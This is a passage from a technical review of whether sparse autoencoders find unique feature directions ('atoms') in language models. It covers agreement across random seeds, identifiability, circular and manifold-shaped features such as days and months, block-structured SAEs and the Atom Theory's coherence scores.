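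Starting the SAEs from the same weights would also weaken a more encouraging result. After only 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the features in the Gemma BatchTopK SAE. Ghosh and colleagues see this as an early sign that the SAE is finding the right features. But in their SAEs with an activation penalty, the two features numbered 2,782 are partners even though their average similarity is below 0.2 and they respond to different things. They may be paired only because they started from the same weights.

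Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features and that training approaches one of them. The first assumption fails if there are no unique atoms, and the second fails if training stops at poor solutions. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine which explanation is right.

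Much longer training did not remove the disagreement between SAEs trained on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens and measured the share of features that almost never reappeared under another seed. That share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of features that reappeared in almost every run kept rising, though more and more slowly.

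### Which features fail to reappear?

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, on a middle layer of GPT-2, using a billion tokens for each. Only the starting weights differed. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs have a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% appeared in some runs but not others, as one would expect if each run stopped at a different local optimum.

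Repeating the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights made most of the stable features disappear, so the agreement between seeds in the trained model must come largely from what the model has learned. The result could easily have been the opposite, since stability in the particle physics network was higher for scrambled data than for real data. The result also makes it hard to believe that GPT-2 has no preferred directions. If atoms are missing, they are probably missing from only part of the space.

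Unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the difference in how often they are active, and removing the unstable features still did much less damage. We would expect this from the recovery principle, since an SAE with limited room should first learn the features that reduce its loss the most.

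The unstable features were not especially rare, however. They were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, or about 1.8 million in a billion, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain why an SAE would fail to learn one. The theory could still explain them as mixtures, because a direction that represents ten rare atoms is active about as often as all ten combined. If so, larger SAEs should separate the mixtures. In a set of runs at several sizes, the unstable share in this layer fell from 8.0% to 5.1% as the SAEs grew to 65,536 features. But in a middle layer of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%.

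Many unstable features responded to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor" or contain "div". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. Spelling features often imply one another, so the directions of the narrower ones may not be unique, as with sport and tennis. SAEs trained from two seeds could learn different directions for an "ab" feature and still activate it on the same words. Matching features by activation would show how often this happens.

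### Why some kinds of SAE agree more

Agreement also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The next table compares several 16,384-feature SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the same layer of GPT-2. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own learned threshold below which its activation is zero.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
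|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with an activation penalty agree more than top-k SAEs do, and they report that earlier studies of SAEs with this penalty on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common. This doesn't necessarily mean that top-k training is worse at finding atoms, because the penalty can create agreement by itself. If several dictionaries reconstruct the vectors equally well, the penalty favours the one with the smallest total activation, whatever the seed. It also favours feature absorption, so the seeds may all agree on a solution in which the "starts with S" feature consistently fails to activate on the word "short".

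SAEs can be made to agree more with little loss of reconstruction quality. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many top-k SAEs, removed near-duplicates and selected the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They initialized a new SAE with these features and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Starting from the features that reappeared least often gave a worse result than starting from random weights.

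The pooled SAE explained only about as much variance as an ordinary one. It should have explained clearly more if ordinary runs stop at poor solutions because they miss atoms that other runs find. The result suggests instead that there are many nearly equivalent solutions. The brief training also made some of the selected features less likely to reappear in other runs, so minimizing the loss can move an SAE away from directions that many seeds share.

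### The same subspace, different directions

Even when individual features don't match, two SAEs may use the same part of the representation space. Suppose one SAE has two perpendicular directions in a plane, and another has the same two rotated by 45 degrees within that plane. The directions differ, but both pairs span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such agreement among the unstable features of GPT-2. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of vectors is spread. Unstable features had an effective rank between 0.59 and 0.65 of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 0.80 for stable ones. The dimensions in which one SAE's unstable directions vary most also accounted well for the unstable directions of other SAEs.

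This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the subspaces are so large. An effective rank of 0.59 corresponds to about 450 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 59% of the squared length of a typical vector. A second test gives more convincing evidence that unstable features from different seeds lie, to some extent, in the same part of the space. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked almost equally well on other SAEs, with F1 scores of about 0.7. Labelling every feature as unstable would score only about 0.2.

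To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Eight features were active at a time, each with strength 1. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always found the 80 generic features, but the learned features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

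This example violates the assumptions of the atomic hypothesis, because 20 directions in one plane fail the lower restricted isometry property. If real unstable features were crowded like this, Postulate 1 would be false for that part of the model. But 450 dimensions, unlike two, have room for thousands of directions that meet the condition, as long as few are active at once. The agreement on subspaces is therefore compatible with unique atoms that the SAEs have failed to separate.

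The artificial data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs used. Gerasimov and colleagues selected examples on which only one unstable learned feature was active. They subtracted the contribution of the stable features from each vector, which left approximately one true feature, and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The centres of the clusters were much closer to the true directions than the learned features were. The method requires the number of hidden features in advance, so it isn't practical for language models. But it shows that seeds can disagree even when the data contain enough information to find the features more accurately. When the researchers fixed the improved directions and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve, so the ordinary loss did not favour the true features.

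### What would make an SAE's solution unique?

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same feature directions, and nearly the same feature strengths for each input, apart from the order and signs of the features. This definition requires only that the runs agree, so the features they agree on need not be the ones the model uses.

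Even with the same dictionary, two SAEs can describe a vector with different features, like the vector (2, 1) in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. A restricted isometry property would rule this out, but it covers far too many combinations of directions to check. Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for the features that two inputs from the data use between them, and they can estimate from samples how well an SAE meets this weaker condition.

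They prove that two SAEs will nearly agree if both meet this condition, both reconstruct almost every vector with a small error, and the data contain varied enough combinations and strengths. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. While checking the proof in Lean, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. Small error is the hardest requirement for real SAEs to meet, particularly if they have fewer features than the model has atoms.

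Nelson and colleagues then changed the SAE in three steps. They allowed negative strengths, so that one direction can represent two opposite properties. They added a penalty that pushes the directions towards satisfying the theorem's condition. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its choice of features five times.

They tested each version on artificial data with 4,096 known features in 768 dimensions, and on activations of Pythia-160M. All the SAEs had 4,096 features, and the Pythia ones used k = 40. In the table, "cosine" is the average similarity of matched directions. "Overlap" is the number of matched features active in both SAEs on the same input, divided by the number active in either.

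| SAE version | Artificial data: error | Cosine | Overlap | Pythia: error | Cosine | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty added | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two ordinary SAEs for Pythia share only about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical input, although their directions are fairly similar.

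On the artificial data, the full set of changes leads to almost perfect agreement. These data have a correct answer, but the standard encoder prevents the SAE from reaching it. With negative strengths allowed, the SAE's directions were already nearly right. A slower algorithm that used those directions to choose the active features reached an overlap of 0.91, compared with 0.49 for the SAE's own encoder. So poor training and weak encoders can cause disagreement when unique atoms exist. The first row exaggerates the problem because the true strengths were negative half the time, which an ordinary top-k SAE of this size can't represent.

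On Pythia and on an image model, the five-step encoder again gave the lowest error, but it also gave the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues think the main remaining obstacle is that the larger encoder is hard to train. Two other explanations are also possible. Pythia may have many more than 4,096 atoms, which would give a flexible encoder more ways to fit what is left over. Some of its activations may also have no unique sparse description, in which case better reconstruction means fitting more of the ambiguous part. If Pythia's activations were built like the artificial data, from 4,096 equally common features, the improved SAE should have worked much better than it did.

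### Building the decomposition into a model

One can also change a model so that it has a convenient decomposition, instead of looking for a unique one in the finished model. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B. They wanted to change one feature without disturbing the others, which is easier if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular.

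They began with an existing SAE of 65,536 features and trained it further with a penalty on the squared dot products between its directions. Then they inserted the SAE in the middle of the language model, froze the SAE's directions and fine-tuned the rest of the model on math word problems. All information that reaches the later layers passes through the SAE, which allows at most 20 active features per token.

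The penalty made the directions more nearly perpendicular. It did not significantly lower the model's accuracy on a standard set of word problems, compared with a version fine-tuned the same way without the penalty. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then solved a problem about the letters Aquaman writes and still reached the correct answer, 624 pages. The researchers report that such replacements worked better with a stronger penalty.

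This result is useful for controlling a model, but it is hardly evidence about the atoms of ordinary models. In the modified Gemma, the vectors leaving the SAE are sparse sums of fixed directions because the researchers built in a bottleneck that ordinary models lack. The result shows that Gemma can learn to do word problems with a dictionary chosen for it, and it might have adapted to a different dictionary just as well. Without the penalty, the SAE's directions were further from perpendicular, so the geometry that Miller and colleagues wanted did not arise by itself, and the atomic hypothesis does not require it.

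The modified model could still help explain why seeds disagree. Its dictionary is known, but its inputs are real text, with the rare features and hierarchies that artificial data usually simplify. Researchers could train new SAEs from several seeds on the built-in SAE's output vectors. If the new SAEs disagreed with each other, the reason could not be that the model lacks a set of basic directions.

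## Features that are not single directions

SAEs could also disagree because some of a model's basic units are not single directions. For example, a model might represent the months of the year, which form a cycle, as positions on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and a plane has no preferred pair of axes. The linear representation hypothesis could still be true of such a model, since two directions span any plane, but no single set of directions would be correct.

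### When a feature can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to every text on which it is active. Any feature with several numbers is a sum of one-dimensional parts, so they needed a test of whether the parts are separate features. They call a feature reducible if its coordinates, after some rotation and shift, split into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

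- The parts are statistically independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The parts are never active together, like features for different breeds of dog.

A circle is irreducible. However one turns the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values.

Real data never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation, which was 0.95 bits for the days of the week in GPT-2. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. A lower share means the feature is less reducible. The days scored 0.475, while an evenly filled circle would score about 0.22. The days score higher because their points bunch together at seven places.

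To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of SAEs by cosine similarity and examined what each group reconstructs by itself. They reasoned that sparsity favours covering a circle with many similar directions over building it from two directions that are always active together. When they scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. In each of these groups, the values lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also had circles for days and months.

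They propose a multi-dimensional version of the superposition hypothesis, in which each vector is a sum of a few irreducible features, and each feature has its own low-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. If every subspace is a line, this is the ordinary superposition hypothesis. They found few interpretable examples and don't know why. Their method may have missed some, or there may not be many.

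### Does the model use the circle?

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test whether models use such circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the questions about days and 125 of those about months.

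They then changed the activations at the word for the starting day or month:

1. They found the five directions along which these activations vary most, and within them a plane in which the days or months form a circle.
2. They moved the activation to the position of a different day or month in this plane.
3. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, so that the rest of the vector could not reveal the original day or month.

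In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. When the researchers tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

They also tested the plane they had found with the SAE in layer 8 of Mistral. In that layer, it was somewhat less effective than a plane fitted to the prompts. After the intervention, the new answer scored 2.01 points higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. But the SAE's plane also worked in layer 6, where the new answer scored 2.32 points higher. When they used the plane fitted to layer 8 in layer 6, the two answers scored about the same.

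This is good evidence that the models use the circle for this task. It also limits how the atomic hypothesis can explain the days. If each day has its own atom and K is at least 2, the lower restricted isometry property requires any four of the seven atoms' directions to be linearly independent, so at most two can lie in the plane of the circle. At least five must therefore have a component outside the plane, but the models could still do the task after the experiment removed those components. The removed components might matter for other tasks, such as repeating the name of the day.

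### Curved sets in language models

Here, a manifold is a smooth, possibly curved set with few dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) considers models whose vectors are sums of points from a few active manifolds. A manifold that is a straight ray from zero is an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

Researchers studied nine gradually varying concepts in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B by putting different values into sentences such as "They are 40 years old." The activations for temperatures formed roughly a line, those for days a circle, those for years a helix and those for colours a bowl-shaped surface. When the researchers moved the activations in small steps from one value to the next, the model's probabilities for words such as "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly.

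An SAE could represent a manifold in three ways:

- **Capture:** A small, fixed group of directions spans the manifold and is active at every point on it. A circle needs two directions.
- **Shattering:** Each direction covers its own stretch of the manifold, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** Many directions overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial vectors, each a sum of points from four of 48 known manifolds. The SAEs captured the manifolds best at a k of about 4, and larger values led to dilution. They then tested five types of SAE on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. Reconstructing a manifold as well as possible took far more features than the manifold has dimensions, so these SAEs also showed dilution.

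Years are a less clear case than the circle of days. Many SAE features for years responded to the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat such features as fragments of one curved object. But a feature for the last digit and a feature for the decade can combine to specify a year, as atoms should.

Manifolds could also help explain why SAEs learn different features. Bhalla and colleagues found that feature directions matched only weakly across different types of SAE, but when they compared only the activations on a particular manifold, the SAEs matched strongly. Several arrangements of directions can cover the same curve, so each SAE may learn a different arrangement. Here the SAEs match in the positions they represent on a known curve, whereas the match between seeds described earlier was between subspaces.

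### Blocks instead of directions

SAEs may break up manifolds because they assume that each feature is a direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changes this assumption by grouping directions into blocks of b and keeping the k blocks that contribute most to each vector. The size of a block's contribution measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block's subspace specifies which version of the concept it is. Rotating the directions within a block changes neither the size nor the position, so the basic unit is the subspace rather than a set of directions.

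On artificial sums of manifolds, the best-matching block recovered 93–97% of a manifold's variance on average, compared with 53% for an ordinary top-k SAE. This comparison puts the SAE at a large disadvantage, because its "block" is a single direction, which can account for at most half the variance of a circle.

A fairer test is how many bits it takes to describe a vector to a given accuracy, including the bits that specify which features are active. With 8,192 blocks of three directions each and 16 blocks active, listing the active blocks takes about 164 bits. For an SAE with the same 24,576 directions and 48 of them active, listing the active directions takes about 497 bits, because any combination of directions is allowed. Blocks allow fewer combinations, so they give a shorter description at the same accuracy only if the data really have features that vary in several dimensions.

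Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for DINOv3, an image model. The best block size was between two and four in one design and between one and three in another, so single directions did as well as blocks in some settings. They regard the advantage of blocks as reliable, but not the exact size that works best.

They also conclude that a typical concept in DINOv3 has about three dimensions, because blocks that could hold 16 dimensions had an average stable rank of about 3. This estimate is uncertain because stable rank depends heavily on the strongest direction in a block, and effective rank, another measure, was about 10 for two of the three designs.

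Fel and colleagues' clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an older image model with neurons that detect curves. Each neuron, and each SAE feature, responds to a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covers all orientations. This suggests that the separate curve detectors are parts of one feature. However, Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would not suit language directly, so their results are weak evidence about language models.

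Even if blocks were the right units for language, much of the atomic hypothesis could still be true, because a model could have one fixed, economical set of subspaces. The uniqueness proofs described earlier find a direction by intersecting the subspaces spanned by different combinations of features, and the same approach could find a plane instead of a line.

### How one-dimensional features can trace a circle

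Peng and colleagues reply that curved structure is compatible with atoms, because correlations between the strengths of one-dimensional features can produce it. Suppose there are twelve month atoms with perpendicular directions. In a text about April, the April atom has strength 1 and the March and May atoms have strength 0.3. Texts about other months follow the same pattern. Because neighbouring months share active atoms, their vectors are closer together than those of distant months. PCA then places the twelve months at equal distances around a circle, although no atom represents a circle.

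In this invented example, the plane of the circle contains only about 40% of the variance, and the rest is spread over nine other dimensions. A two-dimensional feature would have all its variance in that plane. A circle in the first two principal components fits either account, so one has to check the remaining components to tell them apart.

Peng and colleagues looked for such curves in the largest Gemini SAE. For dates, they embedded the 366 strings from "January 1" to "December 31" and selected twelve features related to months. For colours, they embedded the hexadecimal codes that specify colours on web pages and selected eight colour features. In both cases they applied PCA to the strengths alone, so similar directions could not have created the shape. The plots show curved structure like that in the original embeddings.

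These demonstrations show that a few features are enough to trace such curves. But Peng and colleagues chose the features, and filtered the colours, by exploratory inspection. They started with 765 distinct colours and kept 374, leaving out pale, dark and greyish ones. The remaining colours vary mostly in hue, which is naturally circular. A feature for each month is unsurprising, since every date string contains the name of its month. The overlap between neighbouring months is more informative, because without it, twelve equally strong features would put all the months at the same distance from one another.

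The colour features seem to be about colour rather than patterns of characters. They also respond to texts in several languages and to paintings, although the SAE was trained only on text embeddings.

The main limitation of these demonstrations is that an SAE trained on a two-dimensional circle would give much the same result. It would cover the circle with overlapping features, and PCA of their strengths would show a circle. The demonstrations show that atoms can produce curves, but they are not evidence that these curves come from atoms.

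A circle could also come from just two atoms with strengths 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, where θ is the position in the year. These strengths are never negative. But any pair of directions spread slightly wider would also work, so the vectors determine the plane but not the two atoms. Theorem 1 doesn't apply here, because richness requires texts that use one atom without the other. A similar problem arises with sport and tennis, where one feature never occurs without the other.

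### Does tiling explain a circle?

Suppose an SAE covers a circle of radius 1 with n evenly spaced directions. If only one can be active at a time, the largest error is sin(π/n), which is 0.26 for 12 directions and 0.13 for 24. Doubling the number of directions roughly halves the error, but no finite number removes it.

If two neighbouring directions can be active together, three directions are enough to reproduce every point on a circle exactly. But their positions are arbitrary, as in the earlier example of red, green and blue, so tiling can describe the circle perfectly without identifying the model's basic units.

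For the tiles to be atoms, something must fix their positions, such as a component outside the plane that is unique to each tile. One could look for these components using texts that mention opposite months. On a purely two-dimensional circle, the positions of opposite months cancel. If a model represented "March or September" by adding the two positions, it would get the centre of the circle, the same point as for "June or December". Atoms would not cancel, because that would violate the lower restricted isometry property.

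The embeddings of these two phrases will almost certainly differ because the phrases contain different words, so the test is whether they differ along the month directions found from texts that mention only one month. If the embedding of "March or September" contains the March and September directions at close to full strength, the months behave like atoms. If the months instead shrink towards the centre of the circle and the model represents the pair in some other way, a two-dimensional feature describes them better.

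Another test is to compare the tiles of many SAEs. If the tiles are atoms, their positions should stay the same across seeds and training data, and larger SAEs should eventually stop adding new ones. If the tiles only approximate a continuous curve, larger SAEs should keep dividing it more finely, and the boundaries should move from run to run. Ages or temperatures would be better test cases than months, whose names could fix the boundaries in either case.

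### The strong feature hypothesis

The argument about circles assumes that a model's vectors are sums of features of some kind. But this does not follow from the existence of some interpretable directions. The weak feature hypothesis is that models represent many properties along directions, and the experiments with probes and steering support it well. The strong feature hypothesis is that everything a model represents takes this form, that the model computes with these directions, and that each one has a meaning people can understand.

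Researchers usually test properties that are easy to name, such as sentiment or the language of a text. Success with these is weak evidence about the rest of a model's representations. A computer program may use a counter to track how often it has repeated a step, and a language model could have a similar internal variable. Such a variable could have its own direction, and so be an atom, without corresponding to anything a reader would notice in the text. Examining the texts on which it is active might therefore never reveal its purpose.

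A system can also represent something without encoding it explicitly anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may choose one move over another because of a search through thousands of positions. It computes a score for each move, but no internal variable represents the reason for the choice. Similarly, a language model's tendency to pursue a goal might result from many separate habits, with no "goal" feature. Even a complete list of atoms would then not fully describe what the model does, and a safety check that only went through the model's features could miss the tendency.

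None of this contradicts the atomic hypothesis as Peng and colleagues state it. Postulate 1 describes what a vector contains, and tacit knowledge is in the weights that produce and use the vector. The postulate doesn't require atoms to be interpretable either. But it would explain less about a model than the strong feature hypothesis would. For example, knowing that a model has an atom for Arabic text doesn't explain how the model recognises Arabic.

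Their experiments also can't show whether a model computes with atoms, because no later layer processes the embeddings they studied.

### Information in interactions

Another objection is that much of the information in a representation may lie in interactions between features, which a sum of separate features leaves out. For example, "great" means something different in sarcasm than in sincere praise, so a model may need to represent more than "praise" plus "sarcasm".

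If the vector has an extra component whenever two features occur together, the atomic hypothesis can treat the combination as another atom, as long as its direction is not close to a mixture of the two features' directions. This works when a few important combinations have such a component, but not when every pair has one. A text with 20 active features contains 190 pairs, so it would have 210 active features in total, and the description would no longer be short. The combinations would also never occur without their parts, which violates richness.

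A later layer may compute the interaction from the strengths of "praise" and "sarcasm", instead of the interaction being stored in the vector, which can then still be a simple sum. One could test this by checking whether products of feature strengths predict the part of the vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct. If they do on new texts, the vector contains interactions that the SAE's separate features miss. A larger SAE might then find directions for the important ones.

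### What interventions can settle

Unlike correlations, interventions can show whether a model uses some part of a vector. For example, GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months, so having a circle does not imply that a model uses it for arithmetic.

It is much harder to show by intervention that a particular set of directions is the basic one. If changing a direction changes the output, the direction overlaps with something the model uses, but it could still be a mixture. A change within a plane can also be described using any two axes that span the plane, so its effect does not show which axes are basic. Nor does successful control show which kind of unit is basic, since about a hundred neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement in the study mentioned earlier.

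The smooth changes that Bhalla and colleagues observed also fit both accounts. A gradual change from Wednesday to Thursday could be movement along a curve, or a Wednesday atom weakening while a Thursday atom strengthens.

A more informative intervention would add the learned directions for two opposite months, March and September, to a model's activation in a calendar problem, keeping their components outside the plane. If the task is to name the month two months later, a model that reads each month separately should raise the probabilities of both May and November, while a model that reads only an angle should not clearly favor any month, because the two positions cancel. The result would apply only to that task and to the layers that read the activation, but it would show whether the model can use the months as separate features.

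## Other definitions of an atom

Peng and colleagues call a direction an atom if it belongs to the only economical dictionary for a model's representations. Two other groups of researchers use "atom" for directions that meet different requirements, so evidence for one kind of atom may not be evidence for another.

The Atom Theory is the older of these proposals. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* introduced it in September 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The theory requires atoms to be nearly perpendicular, so it first needs a way to measure the angle between two directions.

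### An inner product for atoms

The researchers took the activations of 14 language models at the last token of 128 names of people, places and other entities, and computed the angle between every two activations. In every layer, the angles clustered well away from 90 degrees, although one might expect the vectors of unrelated entities to be roughly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. This happens because all the vectors lean towards one dominant direction, an effect the researchers call representation shift.

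They argue that ordinary angles are the wrong measure. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that token. Multiplying all the final vectors by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the token vectors to compensate, can change the angles without changing the predictions, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles.

The atomic inner product replaces the ordinary dot product of u and v with uᵀSv, where the matrix S makes different atoms perpendicular and gives each atom length 1. If there are exactly as many atoms as dimensions, and A is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, then

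S = (AAᵀ)⁻¹

In the earlier example, the tennis direction (1, 0) and the Djokovic direction (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6 but an atomic inner product of 0. Multiplying the tennis direction by S gives (1, −0.75), the probe that read the tennis feature correctly.

Since the atoms are unknown, the researchers estimated S from 100,000 activations per layer on Wikipedia text. With this estimate, the angles between the entities clustered around 90 degrees, which the researchers take as support for the theory. But this would happen even without atoms, because the estimate rescales the space so that the average squared size of the vectors is the same in every direction. The average inner product of two independent vectors is then at most 1, while their average squared length is d, which is in the thousands for most of these models. Typical angles are therefore close to 90 degrees whatever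 the vectors consist of, as long as the entity activations resemble the Wikipedia ones.

Peng and colleagues don't need a special inner product, because multiplying every representation by an invertible matrix changes the atoms' directions but not which features are active in each text or their relative strengths.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* defines a set of atoms by three properties:

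- **Representability:** every representation is a weighted sum of the atoms.
- **Sparsity:** each sum uses at most K atoms.
- **Separability:** the overlap between any two atoms, measured with the atomic inner product, is at most a small number ε.

Separability allows some overlap because more than d directions can't all be perpendicular in d dimensions. The atomic inner product can't give them all length 1 either, so the researchers rescale them before measuring overlaps. The largest overlap is the coherence μ. If

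μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then each vector has only one code with at most K active atoms, and basis pursuit will find it.

For K = 10, the coherence μ must be below 1/19, or about 0.053, so every pair of atoms must be within about 3 degrees of perpendicular. The codes are then unique by the earlier argument, because no combination of up to 20 atoms can cancel to zero. Each atom in the combination overlaps with at most 19 others, so the combination's squared length is at least (1 − 19μ) times the sum of its squared weights, which is positive when μ is below 1/19.

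Directions can fail this condition, like the earlier coherence test, and still have unique codes. By the Welch bound, a million directions in 3,072 dimensions can meet it only if K is at most 28, whereas random directions have unique codes with up to 1,536 active features.

A more serious limitation is that the condition concerns codes for a given set of directions. It does not establish the main claim of Peng and colleagues, that the set itself is unique. Hu and colleagues, in a later extension of the theory, say that the definition does not impose any particular level of sparsity. Any d linearly independent directions are exactly perpendicular under the inner product calculated from them, and they can reproduce every vector if K = d and strengths can be negative. Without a limit on K, each of the infinitely many such sets therefore counts as a set of atoms.

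### Threshold-activated SAEs

The researchers use threshold-activated SAEs to find atoms. In these SAEs, a unit stays at zero unless its score exceeds a threshold, as in the JumpReLU SAE described earlier. The researchers prove that such an SAE can identify which atoms are active if it has the right directions and probes.

An active atom's score is its own strength plus interference from up to K − 1 other active atoms, while an inactive atom's score is just interference from up to K active atoms. A threshold can separate active from inactive atoms if the weakest active strength is more than ε(2K − 1) times the strongest. With K = 10 and ε = 0.02, the weakest active atom must be more than 0.38 times as strong as the strongest. The recovery theorems of Peng and colleagues instead assume that strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, so some active atoms would be too weak for this threshold.

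The theorem in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* shows that a suitable setting of the SAE exists. The paper describes this as an identifiability result, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find that setting, or that no other setting would reconstruct the data equally well. Even at that setting, interference slightly changes the strengths. The proof treats these errors as zero on average, so the reconstruction of any single vector is only approximate.

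### Scores for neurons, features and atoms

The researchers score a set of units in two ways. Faithfulness, R², is the share of the variance in the representations that the units reconstruct. Stability, q*, measures how nearly the units meet the coherence condition. It is the largest share q for which the condition holds when

- μ is the overlap that a share q of all pairs of units do not exceed, and
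- K is the number of active units that a share q of inputs do not exceed.

Both scores are 1 for ideal atoms. The researchers computed them on the names of about 20,000 entities, and the table gives averages over layers.

| Units | Faithfulness (R²) | Stability (q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, three models | 100% | 0.5% |
| Features of public SAEs, three models | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Threshold-activated SAEs, Gemma2-2B | 99.92% | 99.74% |
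| Threshold-activated SAEs, Gemma2-9B | 99.93% | 99.87% |
| Threshold-activated SAEs, Llama3.1-8B | 99.85% | 99.95% |

The Llama averages leave out the last two layers, where training failed.

The public SAEs are at a disadvantage because they were trained on continuous text, while the threshold-activated SAEs were trained on the entity names themselves. The researchers acknowledge this and say they don't intend the comparison to show that their SAEs are better. They also trained ordinary SAEs, without thresholds, on nine layers of Gemma2-2B. These reached an R² of 91–97% and a q* of 42–83%. Most of the gap in faithfulness therefore comes from the training data, but thresholds improved both scores.

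### What q* measures

The score q* is computed from the overlaps and sparsity of a single dictionary, so it does not measure stability in the sense used earlier in this article, which is whether a feature reappears when an SAE is retrained. Two SAEs could both have a q* above 99% and share no directions.

Random directions would have a high q* if few of them were active at once. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma2-2B typically have an overlap of about 0.02. About 98.8% of random pairs would meet the condition if every input had ten active units, and about 99.9% would if every input had eight. The SAEs in the paper's comparison of three training data sources averaged eight to ten active units per input, so we would expect a q* near 100% even if the directions had no special arrangement.

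The top-k SAEs that Hu and colleagues trained also show that q* depends mostly on how many units are active. With k = 50, the overlap must be below 1/99. About 37% of random pairs would meet this condition in Gemma2-2B, and about 45% in Gemma2-9B, which has more dimensions. The SAEs scored 39% and 49% on Wikipedia text. When Hu and colleagues lowered k to 20, the scores rose to 85% and 93%. A low score therefore doesn't mean that an SAE's directions are unusually similar.

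q* is based on pairs of atoms, although the first version of the theory describes it as the share of atoms that meet the condition. At a score of 99.74%, 0.26% of pairs can overlap too much. The SAEs for Gemma2-2B have more than 36,000 units, so this is over 1.6 million pairs, whereas the uniqueness theorem allows none.

### Are the units the model's own?

Near-perfect reconstruction doesn't show that a model uses these units either. Neurons reconstruct the representations perfectly, but the Atom Theory rejects them as basic units. The SAEs for Gemma2-2B also had more units than there were entities. A dictionary of that size could reconstruct every vector with a separate direction for each entity, without capturing anything the entities have in common.

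The SAEs did not do exactly this, since several units are active for most names. Some of these units make sense, such as one in an early layer of Gemma2-2B that is active for Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and five other Chinese cities. Another early unit is active for Beijing, the Finnish municipality of Siikainen, the film *36 China Town* and the software executive Jim Allchin. A unit like this may help reconstruct the four entities' vectors without representing any property they share.

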